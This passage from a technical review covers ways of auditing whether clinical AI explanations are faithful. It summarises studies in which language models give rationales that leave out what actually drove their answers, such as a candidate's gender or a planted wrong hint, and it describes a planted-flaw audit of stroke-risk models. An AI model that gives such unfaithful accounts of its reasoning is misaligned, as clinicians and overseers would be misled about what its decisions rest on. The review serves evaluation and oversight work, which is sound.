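This is the crudest of the measures. Random changes in the answer inflate it, and confident predictions lower it. If a patient's risk is 0.95, the alert threshold is 0.50 and removing any one of three facts lowers the risk by 0.2, then all three facts matter, but none is decisive because removing one still leaves the risk at 0.75. A low share therefore refutes a claim that each fact was decisive, but not a claim that the facts contributed. Where the interface returns a number, it is better to count how often removing the cited facts moves the prediction in the expected direction, as Shen also does.

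### False citations and omissions

An explanation can be wrong because it cites a fact that had no influence on the prediction (a false citation) or leaves out one that did (an omission). The simplest false citation is a value that isn't in the record, which can be found without queries. Palacios and colleagues compared 70,246 cited values with the patients' charts and found four that did not match. But a value that matches the chart may still have had no effect on the prediction.

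Matton and colleagues give a clear example of omission. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it picked the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

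To measure such gaps, they calculate two numbers for each fact. The measured effect is the average distance between the model's answers before and after an edit. If V is the set of replacement values for fact m, the effect is

$$\text{CE}(m) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x_{m \to v}) \ln \frac{p(y \mid x_{m \to v})}{p(y \mid x)}$$

where y runs over the possible answers. For the swap in the nurse example, this comes to 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The implied effect is how often the model's explanations indicate that the fact mattered, averaged over the original and the edited questions. For gender it is zero.

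Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation between the measured and implied effects across all the facts in a question. A question usually has only a few facts, which makes a correlation computed from that question alone unreliable, so they estimate it with a statistical model that pools information from many questions.

A correlation can't distinguish false citations from omissions, as these invented figures show:

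| Fact | Measured effect on the risk | Share of rationales that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 0.30 | 90% |
| Blood pressure | 0.25 | 80% |
| Lactate | 0.02 | 70% |
| Age | 0.20 | 5% |

The correlation between citation rate and effect is 0.16. Lactate is a false citation for most purposes, and age is an omission. The correlation would rise to 0.79 if the rationales cited lactate only 5% of the time, or to 0.78 if they cited age 70% of the time. It would stay at 0.16 if the model cited every fact half as often. An auditor should therefore report the two errors separately. Here, the rationales regularly cite three facts, one of which, lactate, has almost no effect, and they rarely mention age, which is one of the three facts that do have an effect.

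The measure also doesn't capture the direction of an effect, because the distance between two sets of answers is never negative. If a rationale says that a result raised the risk when the result actually lowered it, the result still has a large measured effect and a high citation rate, so the rationale gets credit for citing it. The auditor has to check the direction separately.

Someone also has to decide whether a rationale implies that a fact mattered, and Matton and colleagues leave that to another language model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, avoid this ambiguity by asking the model directly whether its answer would change without a given part of the input, then removing that part to check. They trained models to answer such questions after finding that language models often cannot explain themselves reliably without training.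 An auditor can ask a hosted chatbot the same question, since a wrong answer is a false claim about the chatbot's own behaviour. But a rationale the chatbot wrote earlier may not have made that claim, so the auditor needs to judge the rationale and the answer separately.

### The same age can raise and lower the risk

Even when a model is very simple and everyone calculates correctly, a vendor and an auditor can disagree about whether a factor raised the risk. Suppose the log-odds of sepsis increase by 0.04 for each year of age, and age does not interact with anything else. The Shapley value of age is then

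$$\phi_{\text{age}} = 0.04 \times (\text{patient's age} - \text{mean age of the reference population})$$

The vendor explains a 70-year-old's score by comparing the patient with its training patients, whose mean age is 50, and reports that age contributed +0.8 to the log-odds of sepsis. The auditor makes the comparison with patients from a geriatric ward, whose mean age is 75, and gets −0.2. The vendor's figure means that age multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 2.2, and the auditor's means that age reduced them by almost a fifth. Both are right, because the patient is older than the vendor's average patient and younger than the auditor's.

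The vendor's and the auditor's attributions both add up to the score, because the baseline changes with the reference population, so checking the sum does not resolve the disagreement. Suppose the patient is otherwise average and has log-odds of −0.5. The vendor's baseline of −1.3 plus its attribution of 0.8 gives −0.5, and so does the auditor's baseline of −0.3 plus its attribution of −0.2. The result of erasure similarly depends on the replacement value. Replacing 70 with 50 lowers the log-odds by 0.8, and replacing it with 75 raises them by 0.2. An auditor could therefore appear to confirm or refute the vendor's claim by choosing the replacement.

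The ImmunoScore's sample screen may contain a case like this. It lists the patient's age of 56 as decreasing the risk. A model in which risk rises steadily with age could produce that explanation if its training patients were older than 56 on average. An auditor using records from a hospital whose patients average 45 could find that the same age raised the same score.

A vendor could also hide a sensitive factor from an explanation through the choice of reference population. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds for patients who need an interpreter. If everyone in the reference population needs one, the attribution for such a patient is zero. A zero on a factor list is therefore not evidence that the model ignores the attribute, but an auditor would find the effect by changing only that field.

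The mean of the reference population is enough to calculate a feature's contribution only when the feature's effect is linear. If a model instead adds 1 to the log-odds of everyone over 65, a 70-year-old's age contributes 1 when the reference patients are all 50, but 0.5 when half of them are 30 and half are 70, even though the mean age is 50 in both populations.

Before a factor list is testable, then, the vendor has to state:

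- which output the attributions explain and on what scale, such as log-odds or score points;
- the reference population, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the calculation;
- how the software fills in the factors it treats as absent, and whether the filled-in values depend on the rest of the record;
- how large an attribution must be to appear on the list, and how much it varies when the software recalculates it.

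Vendors can rarely publish their training records, but they could use a synthetic reference set or a single reference patient. "Compared with a 50-year-old with normal results" is also much easier for a doctor to understand than a comparison with 2,366 people. If the vendor doesn't state which reference it used, the auditor should call the claim that age raised the risk untestable, not false.

The auditor can still check part of the list without knowing the reference population, provided the vendor's interface returns attributions for invented records. In the linear model, changing the patient's age from 70 to 60 lowers the log-odds by 0.4. The attribution for age should therefore fall by 0.4, whether it started at +0.8 or −0.2, and the other attributions should stay the same. If the attributions change in any other way, the model or the vendor's method is more complicated than a simple sum,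 or the list is wrong.

### Consistency and faithfulness

Suppose the vendor has stated its reference values, the auditor replaces the cited lactate with the reference value, and the predicted risk falls. Jiang and colleagues caution that a change in output after an edit does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful. The edited record may be unlike the data the model was trained on, or replacing some other result may have just as large an effect. The explanation may also cite the right fact but give the wrong reason. For example, it might describe the lactate as a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues when the model is responding to the fact that someone ordered the test.

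A generic explanation can also pass the removal test. Software that printed "raised lactate" under every high score for a patient with a raised lactate would often pass, even though it never looked at how the model reached the score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that a check must be able to refute an explanation to count as a check. One way to apply this is to swap the explanations of two patients with similar scores. If each patient's record passes equally well with the other's explanation, the test has not shown that the explanations describe individual predictions.

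Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) raise a more fundamental objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They argue that tests of this kind measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's answers and explanations fit together when someone edits the input. They regard this as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model might produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree, and nobody could tell from the outputs.

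They also ran existing tests on 11 open-weight models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. When one small Llama 2 model judged whether one sentence followed from another, the share of its explanations rated faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. The results differed partly because some tests examined explanations written after the answer and others a chain of thought written before it. But the results still ranged from 1% to 58% among the chain-of-thought tests alone. GPT-2, which barely reacted to the edits, scored 0% on some of these tests and 100% on others, depending on whether the test counted an unchanged answer as faithful or unfaithful.

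Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It needs the model's probabilities, and they class it as a measure of self-consistency too.

The objection applies mainly to free-text rationales, since a factor list is only a claim about inputs and outputs. Even for rationales, an auditor can usefully test a condition that every correct rationale must meet. If, according to a rationale, the patient's sex played no part, but the diagnosis repeatedly changes when the auditor changes the sex, the rationale is wrong, whatever happens inside the model.

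One reply is to define faithfulness so that behaviour is what counts. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. They gave five language models a case and another model's answer to it, then asked them to predict that model's answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation. If A is the accuracy of the predictions, the score is

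$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

For example, an increase in accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.30. The gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, some of which concerned heart disease and breast cancer. Models' explanations of their own answers helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answers, so the models' own explanations were not just generic.

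Mayne and colleagues also criticise tests that change one fact at a time, because these miss interactions and can produce medically inconsistent patients. They used real records that differed in at most two features. Their approach suits a hosted model because it needs only queries, but a good average can hide bad individual explanations. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 declined to swerve a car away from four men and towards four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the genders were swapped.

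*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) distinguishes causal from explanatory faithfulness. Reasoning is causally faithful if it helped produce the answer, so only reasoning that a model writes before its answer can qualify. An explanation written afterwards can still be explanatorily faithful if it correctly identifies what influenced the answer. Most vendor explanations come after the prediction, so an auditor should hold them to the explanatory standard, which is the one that can be tested by changing the input.

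Another reply is to check whether the tests can distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models to obtain pairs of explanations, one known to be faithful and the other known to be unfaithful. A test's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it rates the faithful explanation higher, so random guessing would score about 50%. An auditor can do something similar with a small model whose rule is known, such as one that uses only lactate and blood pressure. If the audit cannot distinguish a correct explanation of that model from one that cites age and temperature, its verdict on the vendor's explanation is very weak evidence.

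## Tests of medical language models

Three studies used removal tests to check whether language models rely on the facts they cite when they answer medical questions. Matton et al. and Afolabi et al. tested hosted models, while *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested one hosted model and five open-weight ones. All three took their questions from MedQA, a public collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The studies differ greatly in how often they repeated each query, so some of their results are much easier to trust than others.

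### Influential facts missing from the explanation

Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 30 exam questions described earlier and the 314 altered versions that each lacked one fact. Each model answered every original and altered question 50 times, writing out its reasoning each time, for a total of 17,200 responses per model.

Even 50 answers give only a rough estimate of how much one fact matters, so they fitted a single statistical model to the whole set. It assumes that facts in the same category, such as clinical tests or symptoms, have effects of similar size, although a test result may favour an answer in one question and count against it in another. The estimate for any single result therefore moves towards the typical size for its category. This reduces noise, but an unusually influential fact may look weaker than it is. A second model of the same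 kind estimates the correlation between the measured effects and how often the explanations cite each fact:

| Model | Correlation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

A correlation of zero would mean that a reader could learn nothing about the effects from the citations. All three correlations are probably above zero, but their intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the same models scored 0.75, 0.56 and 0.62, so a score on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

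The individual cases are more informative than the averages. In one question, a 19-year-old woman collapses during cheerleading practice with a blood pressure of 88/55 and a pulse of 55. She is alert and oriented when she reaches the emergency department, but insists that she is fat and refuses both further fluids and hospital meals. The question asks for the best long-term management, and the options include cognitive-behavioural therapy and inpatient psychiatric therapy. Matton and colleagues report these effects and citation rates:

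| Fact | Claude: effect | Claude: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

The effects are distances between sets of answers, as defined in the previous section. If a model's preference for one of two options fell from 90% to 60%, the effect would be 0.31, and a fall from 90% to 77% would give 0.07. The woman's mental status affected Claude's answers more than any other fact, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. A clinician who read them would have checked the blood pressure and learned little about what the answer depended on.

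GPT-4o's figures can't support a similar conclusion. If a model alternates between two options, raw counts from 50 answers per version produce a distance of about 0.02 even for a fact with no effect. Pooling reduces this error, but effects of 0.02 and 0.04 are still too small to rank.

The low effect of the vital signs should also be interpreted with care, because the question still describes a patient who collapsed and received a litre of fluid on the way to hospital, so a model could guess that her blood pressure was low. Across the 30 questions, clinical tests tended to have relatively large effects on all three models, but the explanations cited some tests constantly and others hardly at all. Test results are therefore a good starting point for an auditor with a limited number of queries.

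### Redacting the evidence a model quotes

Afolabi and colleagues queried GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their vendors' interfaces, with default settings, on a random sample of 100 questions. They asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with "REDACTED" and had the model answer again. This removes the fact on which a reasoning step rests, although they describe it as removing the step itself.

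| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the full question | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy after a redaction | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Redactions that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Redactions that made a right answer wrong | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Redactions that made a wrong answer right | 31% | 14% | 22% |

From the last two rows, Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, which they take as a sign that the rationales were frequently unfaithful. But the two rows have very different bases. GPT-5 got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. With one redaction per question, a 5% rate of harm spoils between four and five of the right answers, and a 31% rate of rescue repairs two or three of the wrong ones. Redactions therefore did more harm than good, which is why accuracy fell for all three models.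 (The paper's main text puts Claude's fall at one point, but the rates of harm and rescue imply about eight, as in its appendix.)

Chance also inflates the rescue rate. A model's answers often vary between repeats of a question it gets wrong. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time but is wrong on the first try, sending the same question again will "rescue" the answer 60% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues report no such repeats, so it is unclear how much of the 31% came from the redactions. The same doubt applies to the 10% to 12% of redactions that changed an answer, because even a model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time can answer two identical queries differently 9.5% of the time.

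On the other hand, single redactions can miss real reliance. The paper's sample prompt describes a baby boy with silver hair, recurrent infections and unusual white blood cells. One of the model's quotations is "recurrent bacterial infections". The software redacts it, but the next sentence still says that he has been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections", so the fact remains in the prompt. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on influence. The 10% figure is not a usable estimate of how many stated reasons mattered, because chance raises it and redundancy lowers it.

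### Following a wrong hint

Their hint test gives much clearer evidence, because the effects are far too large to be noise. They added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Answers that followed the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
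| Rationales that acknowledged the hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

When given a hint, the models changed 72% to 82% of their answers, but the rationales from GPT-5 and Gemini left out the hint, which was clearly the main influence on most of those answers. The software that looked for acknowledgements of the hint searched for wording such as "based on the hint" and deliberately ignored wording such as "despite the hint", so it may have missed subtle cases. Spot checks by human readers agreed with the software's results.

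Claude's disclosures did not make its answers safer. It followed the wrong hint in 80% of cases whether or not its rationale acknowledged the hint. When the hint named the right option, none of its 100 rationales acknowledged it. However, Claude had already answered 89 of those questions correctly without the hint, and the hint changed only 11 answers, which makes the missing acknowledgments less damning.

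The hint "the correct answer is option B" is artificial because it is close to an instruction, and some models may just do what the user seems to want. A hospital could run a more realistic test by adding a sentence such as "the referring doctor suspects pulmonary embolism" to a note. If the diagnosis follows the suggestion but the explanation cites only laboratory results, the explanation omits an influence the doctor would want to know about.

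Afolabi and colleagues also tried a subtler cue, showing the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B. The models wrongly picked B in only 1% to 2% of cases, and none of the rationales mentioned the position of the answer. For GPT-5 and Claude, leaving it out seems accurate, because the position had hardly any effect. This is less clear for Gemini, whose accuracy was 80% when the correct answer was at B and 97% when it was elsewhere. The order of the options apparently did affect its answers, but not in the direction the test was designed to detect.

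### Do correct answers come with worse explanations?

Bolla and colleagues gave 150 questions to the hosted model GPT-4o mini and five open-weight models. Two of the five, MedGemma 27B and OpenBioLLM 8B, are specialised in medicine. The others are MiniMax M2.5, GLM-4.7 Flash and the 32B version of DeepSeek R1 Distill. Each model answered a question and cited its key clinical concepts, usually five. The researchers then removed the explicit mention of one concept at a time and asked again. They call a concept causal if removing it changed the answer.

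By this measure, only 23.3% of the cited concepts were causal. The scores for the individual models average 25%, a minor difference that may arise because one figure averages over concepts and the other over questions. More surprisingly, the share was higher when the model's answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was correct (21.2%). The researchers also asked every question ten times and found that the more consistently a model answered, the lower its score (rank correlation −0.466).

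The study presents this result as a warning that a model may reach the right answer through an undisclosed shortcut, then justify it in plausible clinical language. An answer that never varies may reflect a stable shortcut instead of stable reasoning. If this is right, a hospital should be most suspicious of the explanations for its model's most reliable answers. But the study does not rule out two more mundane explanations for the result.

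### Answers that change by chance

The score counts any change of answer as evidence that the removed concept mattered. But when a model is almost evenly split between two options, its answer will often change even if the concept didn't matter. These near-ties are most common on difficult questions, which models also tend to get wrong.

A model that no removal affects could produce almost exactly the reported figures. Such a model might give its usual answer 88% of the time and one other answer 12% of the time on questions it gets right, with a split of 73% to 27% on questions it gets wrong. Comparing one answer before each removal with one answer after it would then give scores of 0.21 on the first group and 0.39 on the second. The model would also produce the negative correlation with consistency, because less consistent answers are more likely to differ between any two runs.

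The real models were somewhat steadier than this imaginary one, at about 88% consistency overall compared with 85%. Bolla and colleagues did not use repeats of the unchanged question as a baseline for the removals, but they did publish each model's consistency, from which it is possible to calculate a minimum. If a model's most common answer turns up in 92% of runs, two identical queries will disagree at least 8% of the time, because no answer has more than a 92% chance of coming up again. The study also measured how often the answer changed when GPT-4o mini reworded the question and kept all the clinical details:

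| Model | Changed after removing a cited concept | Changed after rewording | Minimum change from resending |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| MedGemma 27B | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 28% | 51% | 27% |

Chance could account for nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score. Across the six models, the minimum averages about 12%, or half of the 25%. Rewording changed 22.5% of answers on average, almost as many as removal did, but it disturbs far more of the text than a single deletion, so it isn't a pure measure of noise. The same three researchers (Purkayastha and colleagues) ran another study with the same six models and apparently the same questions. In that study, adding a sentence with the patient's age, sex and race changed 20.3% of answers.

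DeepSeek and MedGemma are the exceptions. Removing a concept changed their answers more than twice as often as rewording the question did, so at least some of the concepts they cited affected their answers.

These minimums come from runs at a temperature of 0.7, but the paper gives no temperature for the removal queries. If the researchers ran those queries at zero, there would be much less chance variation to explain the scores.

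The paper's worked example, a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, gives little reason for confidence in the test, however. GPT-4o mini cited five concepts, and the test classed three of them as causal. Two of the three, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are the model's own conclusions and don't appear in the case as printed, so there was nothing to remove from the description. One of the answer options was a low level of parathyroid hormone. If the software deleted that option, the answer the model had chosen was no longer available, and it naturally gave a different one. Bolla and colleagues also use this case to illustrate rewording, and the model's answer changed on one of three attempts even though every clinical detail was kept.

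### Questions with several sufficient clues

The other explanation is redundancy. An easy exam question usually contains several clues that point to the same diagnosis, so a model that uses all of them will still answer correctly when one is missing. A hard question may depend on a single finding. Because correct answers come more often from easy questions, they would then have lower scores even if every explanation were faithful. The scores rose with difficulty (rank correlation 0.408), which fits this explanation, though only 23 questions counted as hard.

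Redundancy would also explain why removing a symptom changed the answer 19.2% of the time, compared with 31.8% for an anatomical finding. Bolla and colleagues advise clinicians to treat explanations based on symptoms with caution, but a patient with one symptom of an illness tends to have others. If a question mentions fever, chills and sweating, a model can still recognise an infection when any one of them is removed.

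Even without redundancy, a confident model can keep its answer when an important fact is removed. If removing a finding lowers the log-odds of the favored diagnosis by 1.25, a model choosing between two diagnoses keeps its answer if it was 99% sure, but one that was 70% sure drops to 40% and switches.

Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues can distort their score, and recommend removing several concepts at once in future work. They also note that a deletion may leave a model's background knowledge intact. This matters for MedQA because it has been public for years. A model that has memorized a question from its training data might answer it without using any of the clinical facts, and its explanation would then be unfaithful in the way the researchers suspect.

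The low overlap between the concepts that different models cite is also weak evidence that they reason differently. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts, which the paper presents as agreement without common reasoning. But when the same model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14%, so two models could reason identically and still cite mostly different concepts.

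### A design that separates the explanations

The rival explanations predict different results in tests that need only queries:

| Test | The model uses an uncited shortcut | The cited facts are redundant | The answer wavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend the unchanged question | The answer rarely changes | The answer rarely changes | The answer changes as often as after a removal |
| Remove all the cited facts together | The answer rarely changes | The answer often changes | The answer changes no more often than after resending |
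| Remove equally many uncited facts | The answer often changes, unless the shortcut is memory | The answer rarely changes | The answer changes no more often than after resending |

The first test may need no new queries, because the researchers already have ten answers to every original question. They could compare the scores for a model's correct and incorrect answers, using only the questions on which it gave the same answer all ten times. If correct answers still scored much lower, chance would no longer be a good explanation for the gap. Removing all the cited facts, and separately an equal number of uncited ones, would take 3,000 new queries per model at ten answers per version.

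The six models answered the same 150 questions, so the researchers could also compare, within each question, the models that got it right with those that got it wrong. This would be fairer than comparing easy questions with hard ones, because the clues are the same for every model. Where an interface reports log-probabilities, changes in log-odds would also reveal effects too small to change a confident answer. Until someone runs such tests, the finding that correct answers have less faithful explanations is little more than an interesting possibility.

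### Cited passages compared with random ones

Comparing deletions of the quoted evidence with random deletions deals with chance more directly, because random variation in a model's answers affects both. Shen used this approach on clinical trial protocols, the documents that set out how researchers will run a trial. Two language models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, read 250 protocols, estimated the probability that each trial would stop early and quoted up to five pieces of evidence for each estimate. Shen then deleted either the quoted passages or random passages of similar number and length, and resubmitted each protocol.

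| | deepseek-v4-flash | GPT-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|
| Average change without the cited passages | 0.152 | 0.109 |
| Average change without random passages | 0.110 | 0.091 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Predictions that stayed the same without the cited passages | 37% | 14% |
| Quotations that Shen could not find in the protocol | 17% | 16% |

The change of 0.109 for GPT-5.6-terra is weak support for its rationales, because the random comparison showed that almost any passages would have produced a change nearly as large. The rationales did better when the models predicted how many participants a trial would enrol, with ratios of about 1.8 for both models. One possible reason for the difference is that neither model predicted early stopping well. Their balanced accuracy was 61% and 63%, where guessing gives 50%, so their forecasts may have had no firm basis for a rationale to report.

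Rounding partly explains why 37% of predictions did not change. deepseek-v4-flash gave only 14 different probabilities, all multiples of five percentage points, so small effects disappeared. An auditor who asks a chatbot to state a probability in its reply is likely to have the same problem.

### From exam questions to patient records

Exam questions are a poor substitute for patient records. An exam question contains a few facts, most of them relevant, and always has a correct option. A real record runs to many pages, repeats the same diagnosis in notes, prescriptions and billing codes, and may not contain enough information to answer the question. Removing one piece of information at a time should therefore reveal even less about a model's reliance on a fact in real records than in exam questions.

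Palacios and colleagues audited their system Cedar, which runs on the hosted model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cedar predicts outcomes such as high blood pressure in children with diabetes and cites the chart values behind each prediction. The team tested 110 predictions from the records of a children's hospital in Texas by hiding chart values from the model. Hiding one cited value moved the predicted risk by ten percentage points or more in only 8% of cases for type 2 diabetes and 5% for type 1. Hiding the ten most important values together had about five times the effect of hiding ten random ones. The cited values therefore mattered mostly as a group.

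The system cited 26 to 29 values per prediction, which weakens the earlier result that the cited values alone reproduced the predictions. It is unclear how well an equally long random list would have reproduced them, because the researchers made a random comparison only for the test that hides cited values. The audit is also small, with at most ten patients per outcome, and the researchers were testing their own system.

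They then had two specialists in childhood diabetes read 63 of the explanations without the predicted probabilities. One specialist could tell what Cedar had predicted in 92.1% of cases, and the other in 88.9%. But both specialists made the same mistake as Cedar in 24 of its 31 errors. Palacios and colleagues conclude that Cedar's errors cannot be detected from its rationale. A hospital that relied on doctors reading the explanations to catch bad predictions would miss most of them, even if every explanation were faithful.

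### Editing the reasoning

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues changed the model's written reasoning, whereas the tests so far change the facts in the input. They tested two open-weight models that answer questions about medical images, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on 1,000 questions each. About half the questions had closed answers, mostly yes or no, and the main results come from these.

LLaVA-Med is the model described earlier whose answers matched the edited reasoning far more often when the text appeared as the model's own than when it appeared as outside evidence. The difference was much smaller for MedGemma, whose answers matched the edit 61.6% of the time when the text appeared as its own and 55.9% when it appeared as evidence. An auditor with only query access can supply the text only as evidence. That auditor would have come close to the right figure for MedGemma but far from it for LLaVA-Med,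 and would not have known which estimate was accurate.

Unlike the exam studies, this study has a useful baseline. Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical detail altered only 1.7% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 2.8% of MedGemma's, so chance explains very little of the effect.

The label on the evidence also mattered. LLaVA-Med adopted the edited finding 34.3% of the time when the prompt called it "Evidence" but only 16.0% of the time when the prompt called it the model's own earlier finding. Whether the prompt attributed the finding to a senior radiologist or a medical student made no detectable difference to LLaVA-Med. MedGemma, by contrast, responded to the seniority of the source but not to the claim that the finding was its own. An auditor using this method should try several labels and publish the exact wording. Both models were least likely to follow an edit that swapped left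 and right, which is worrying because that distinction can decide which lung a surgeon operates on.

### Results from older models

Vendors have since released successors to all the hosted models in the three MedQA studies. Matton and colleagues tested mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models in the hint test date from 2025. Shen tested the most recent OpenAI model in any of these studies, GPT-5.6-terra, but on trial protocols rather than questions about patients.

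GPT-3.5 was the least advanced of the three models that Matton and colleagues tested, yet it had the highest score on both sets of questions. The intervals are too wide to show whether capability makes any difference. A hospital therefore can't safely assume that a newer model explains itself better, and it should rerun the hint test on the exact version that its vendor uses. Sending 100 questions, once with a wrong hint and once without, takes only 200 queries. A vendor can withdraw a hosted model at any time, and after that nobody can check the published result. Open-weight models avoid this problem, because anyone can download the same versions and repeat Bolla and colleagues' removals with the missing baseline.

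## Audits of clinical risk models and image classifiers

Nobody knows which clinical facts the language models in the MedQA studies used. When a model's explanation cited a finding but removing that finding didn't change the answer, either the explanation or the removal test could have been wrong. Researchers can tell which only if they already know what the model relies on, and the surest way to know that is to plant a defect in the model themselves. They then test whether an auditor who doesn't know about the defect can find it.

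The test also needs copies without a planted flaw. An auditor who flagged every feature of every model would find all the planted flaws, and only the clean copies would show that the reports were worthless.

### Thirty-two stroke models

In November 2026, Liu and Yang published a test of this kind in which the auditor was a language model. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Each of their models used 25 facts recorded when a patient joined the trial, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness. Four models predicted death within six months, and four predicted death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, they trained a logistic regression, a set of gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and terms for a few pairs of inputs.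 The eight models were about equally accurate, with areas under the curve of about 0.79.

They then made three flawed copies of each model by adding a function δ to its log-odds:

$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x)$$

| Flaw | What δ does | One of the planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted group | Subtracts 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions | Women who have lost half their field of vision |
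| Reversed risk factor | Subtracts twice the factor's effect | Drowsiness lowers the risk |
| Implausible step | Adds or subtracts 1 above a cut-off | The risk jumps at a systolic pressure of 159 |

Subtracting 1 from the log-odds lowers a risk of 50% to 27%. If drowsiness originally raised a patient's log-odds by 0.8, subtracting 1.6 reverses the effect to −0.8.

The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its only tool ran calculations in Python and returned the audited model's log-odds for any list of invented patients. Astra had no access to weights, files or the internet. Its task was to write a formula that reproduced the model and to list problems and unexpected relationships. The prompt did not mention planted flaws. Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions. The median session took 16 minutes and used the tool 12 times. Each use could cover many patients, so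 Astra could query the models far more freely than it could through an interface that scores one record at a time.

Liu and Yang fixed the marking rules before the first audit, and a program applied them. While reviewing the set-up, they noticed that the tool's error messages showed the layer of code that added the flaw, so one failed calculation could have given Astra the answer. They corrected this before any audit. After the audits, they read the tool calls to check for cheating and found that none in the query-only audits had tried to look inside the tool or the model.

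### How closely the formulas matched

Astra's formulas are surrogate models. On patients who joined the trial later, they reproduced the audited models' log-odds with a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match. A standard surrogate that the researchers fitted reached 0.959. Astra's formulas were too long for a clinician to understand at a glance, with a median of 128 terms compared with the standard surrogate's 42. The neural networks were the hardest to reproduce, with a mean R² of 0.941.

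A formula can have a high R² and still omit the flaw. The smallest planted group contained 6% of patients, and shifting that group's log-odds by 1 adds only about 0.06 to the variance across all patients. If the log-odds had a standard deviation of 1.5, a formula could omit that shift and still have an R² of 0.975. Auditors therefore have to search separately for errors that affect small groups of patients.

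### Sixty-nine of 72 audits

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models, or 96%. The three audits of any one model always agreed, so the repeats added no information about how often Astra would succeed on a new model. Liu and Yang accounted for this with an effective sample size. For n audits, with m audits per model and a correlation of ρ between audits of the same model, it is

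$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{72}{1 + 2 \times 1} = 24$$

With 24 models, the 95% interval runs from 80% to 99%. Treating the 72 audits as independent would have given a lower limit of 88%, which is too high.

The one flaw that Astra missed, in all three audits, was in a logistic regression that predicted death. Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are. This was the smallest of the eight effects they reversed. The disorder raised the log-odds by an average of 0.29 in the clean model, while the other seven reversals involved effects of 0.44 to 1.75.

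Size may not be the only reason, however. Reversing the effect of visuospatial disorder shifted the affected patients' log-odds by 0.58 on average. Reversing the effect of atrial fibrillation in a neural network produced only a slightly larger shift, 0.63, and Astra found that flaw every time. Recognising a reversal requires knowing which direction is medically right, and Astra's knowledge may have been less certain for visuospatial disorder than for atrial fibrillation.

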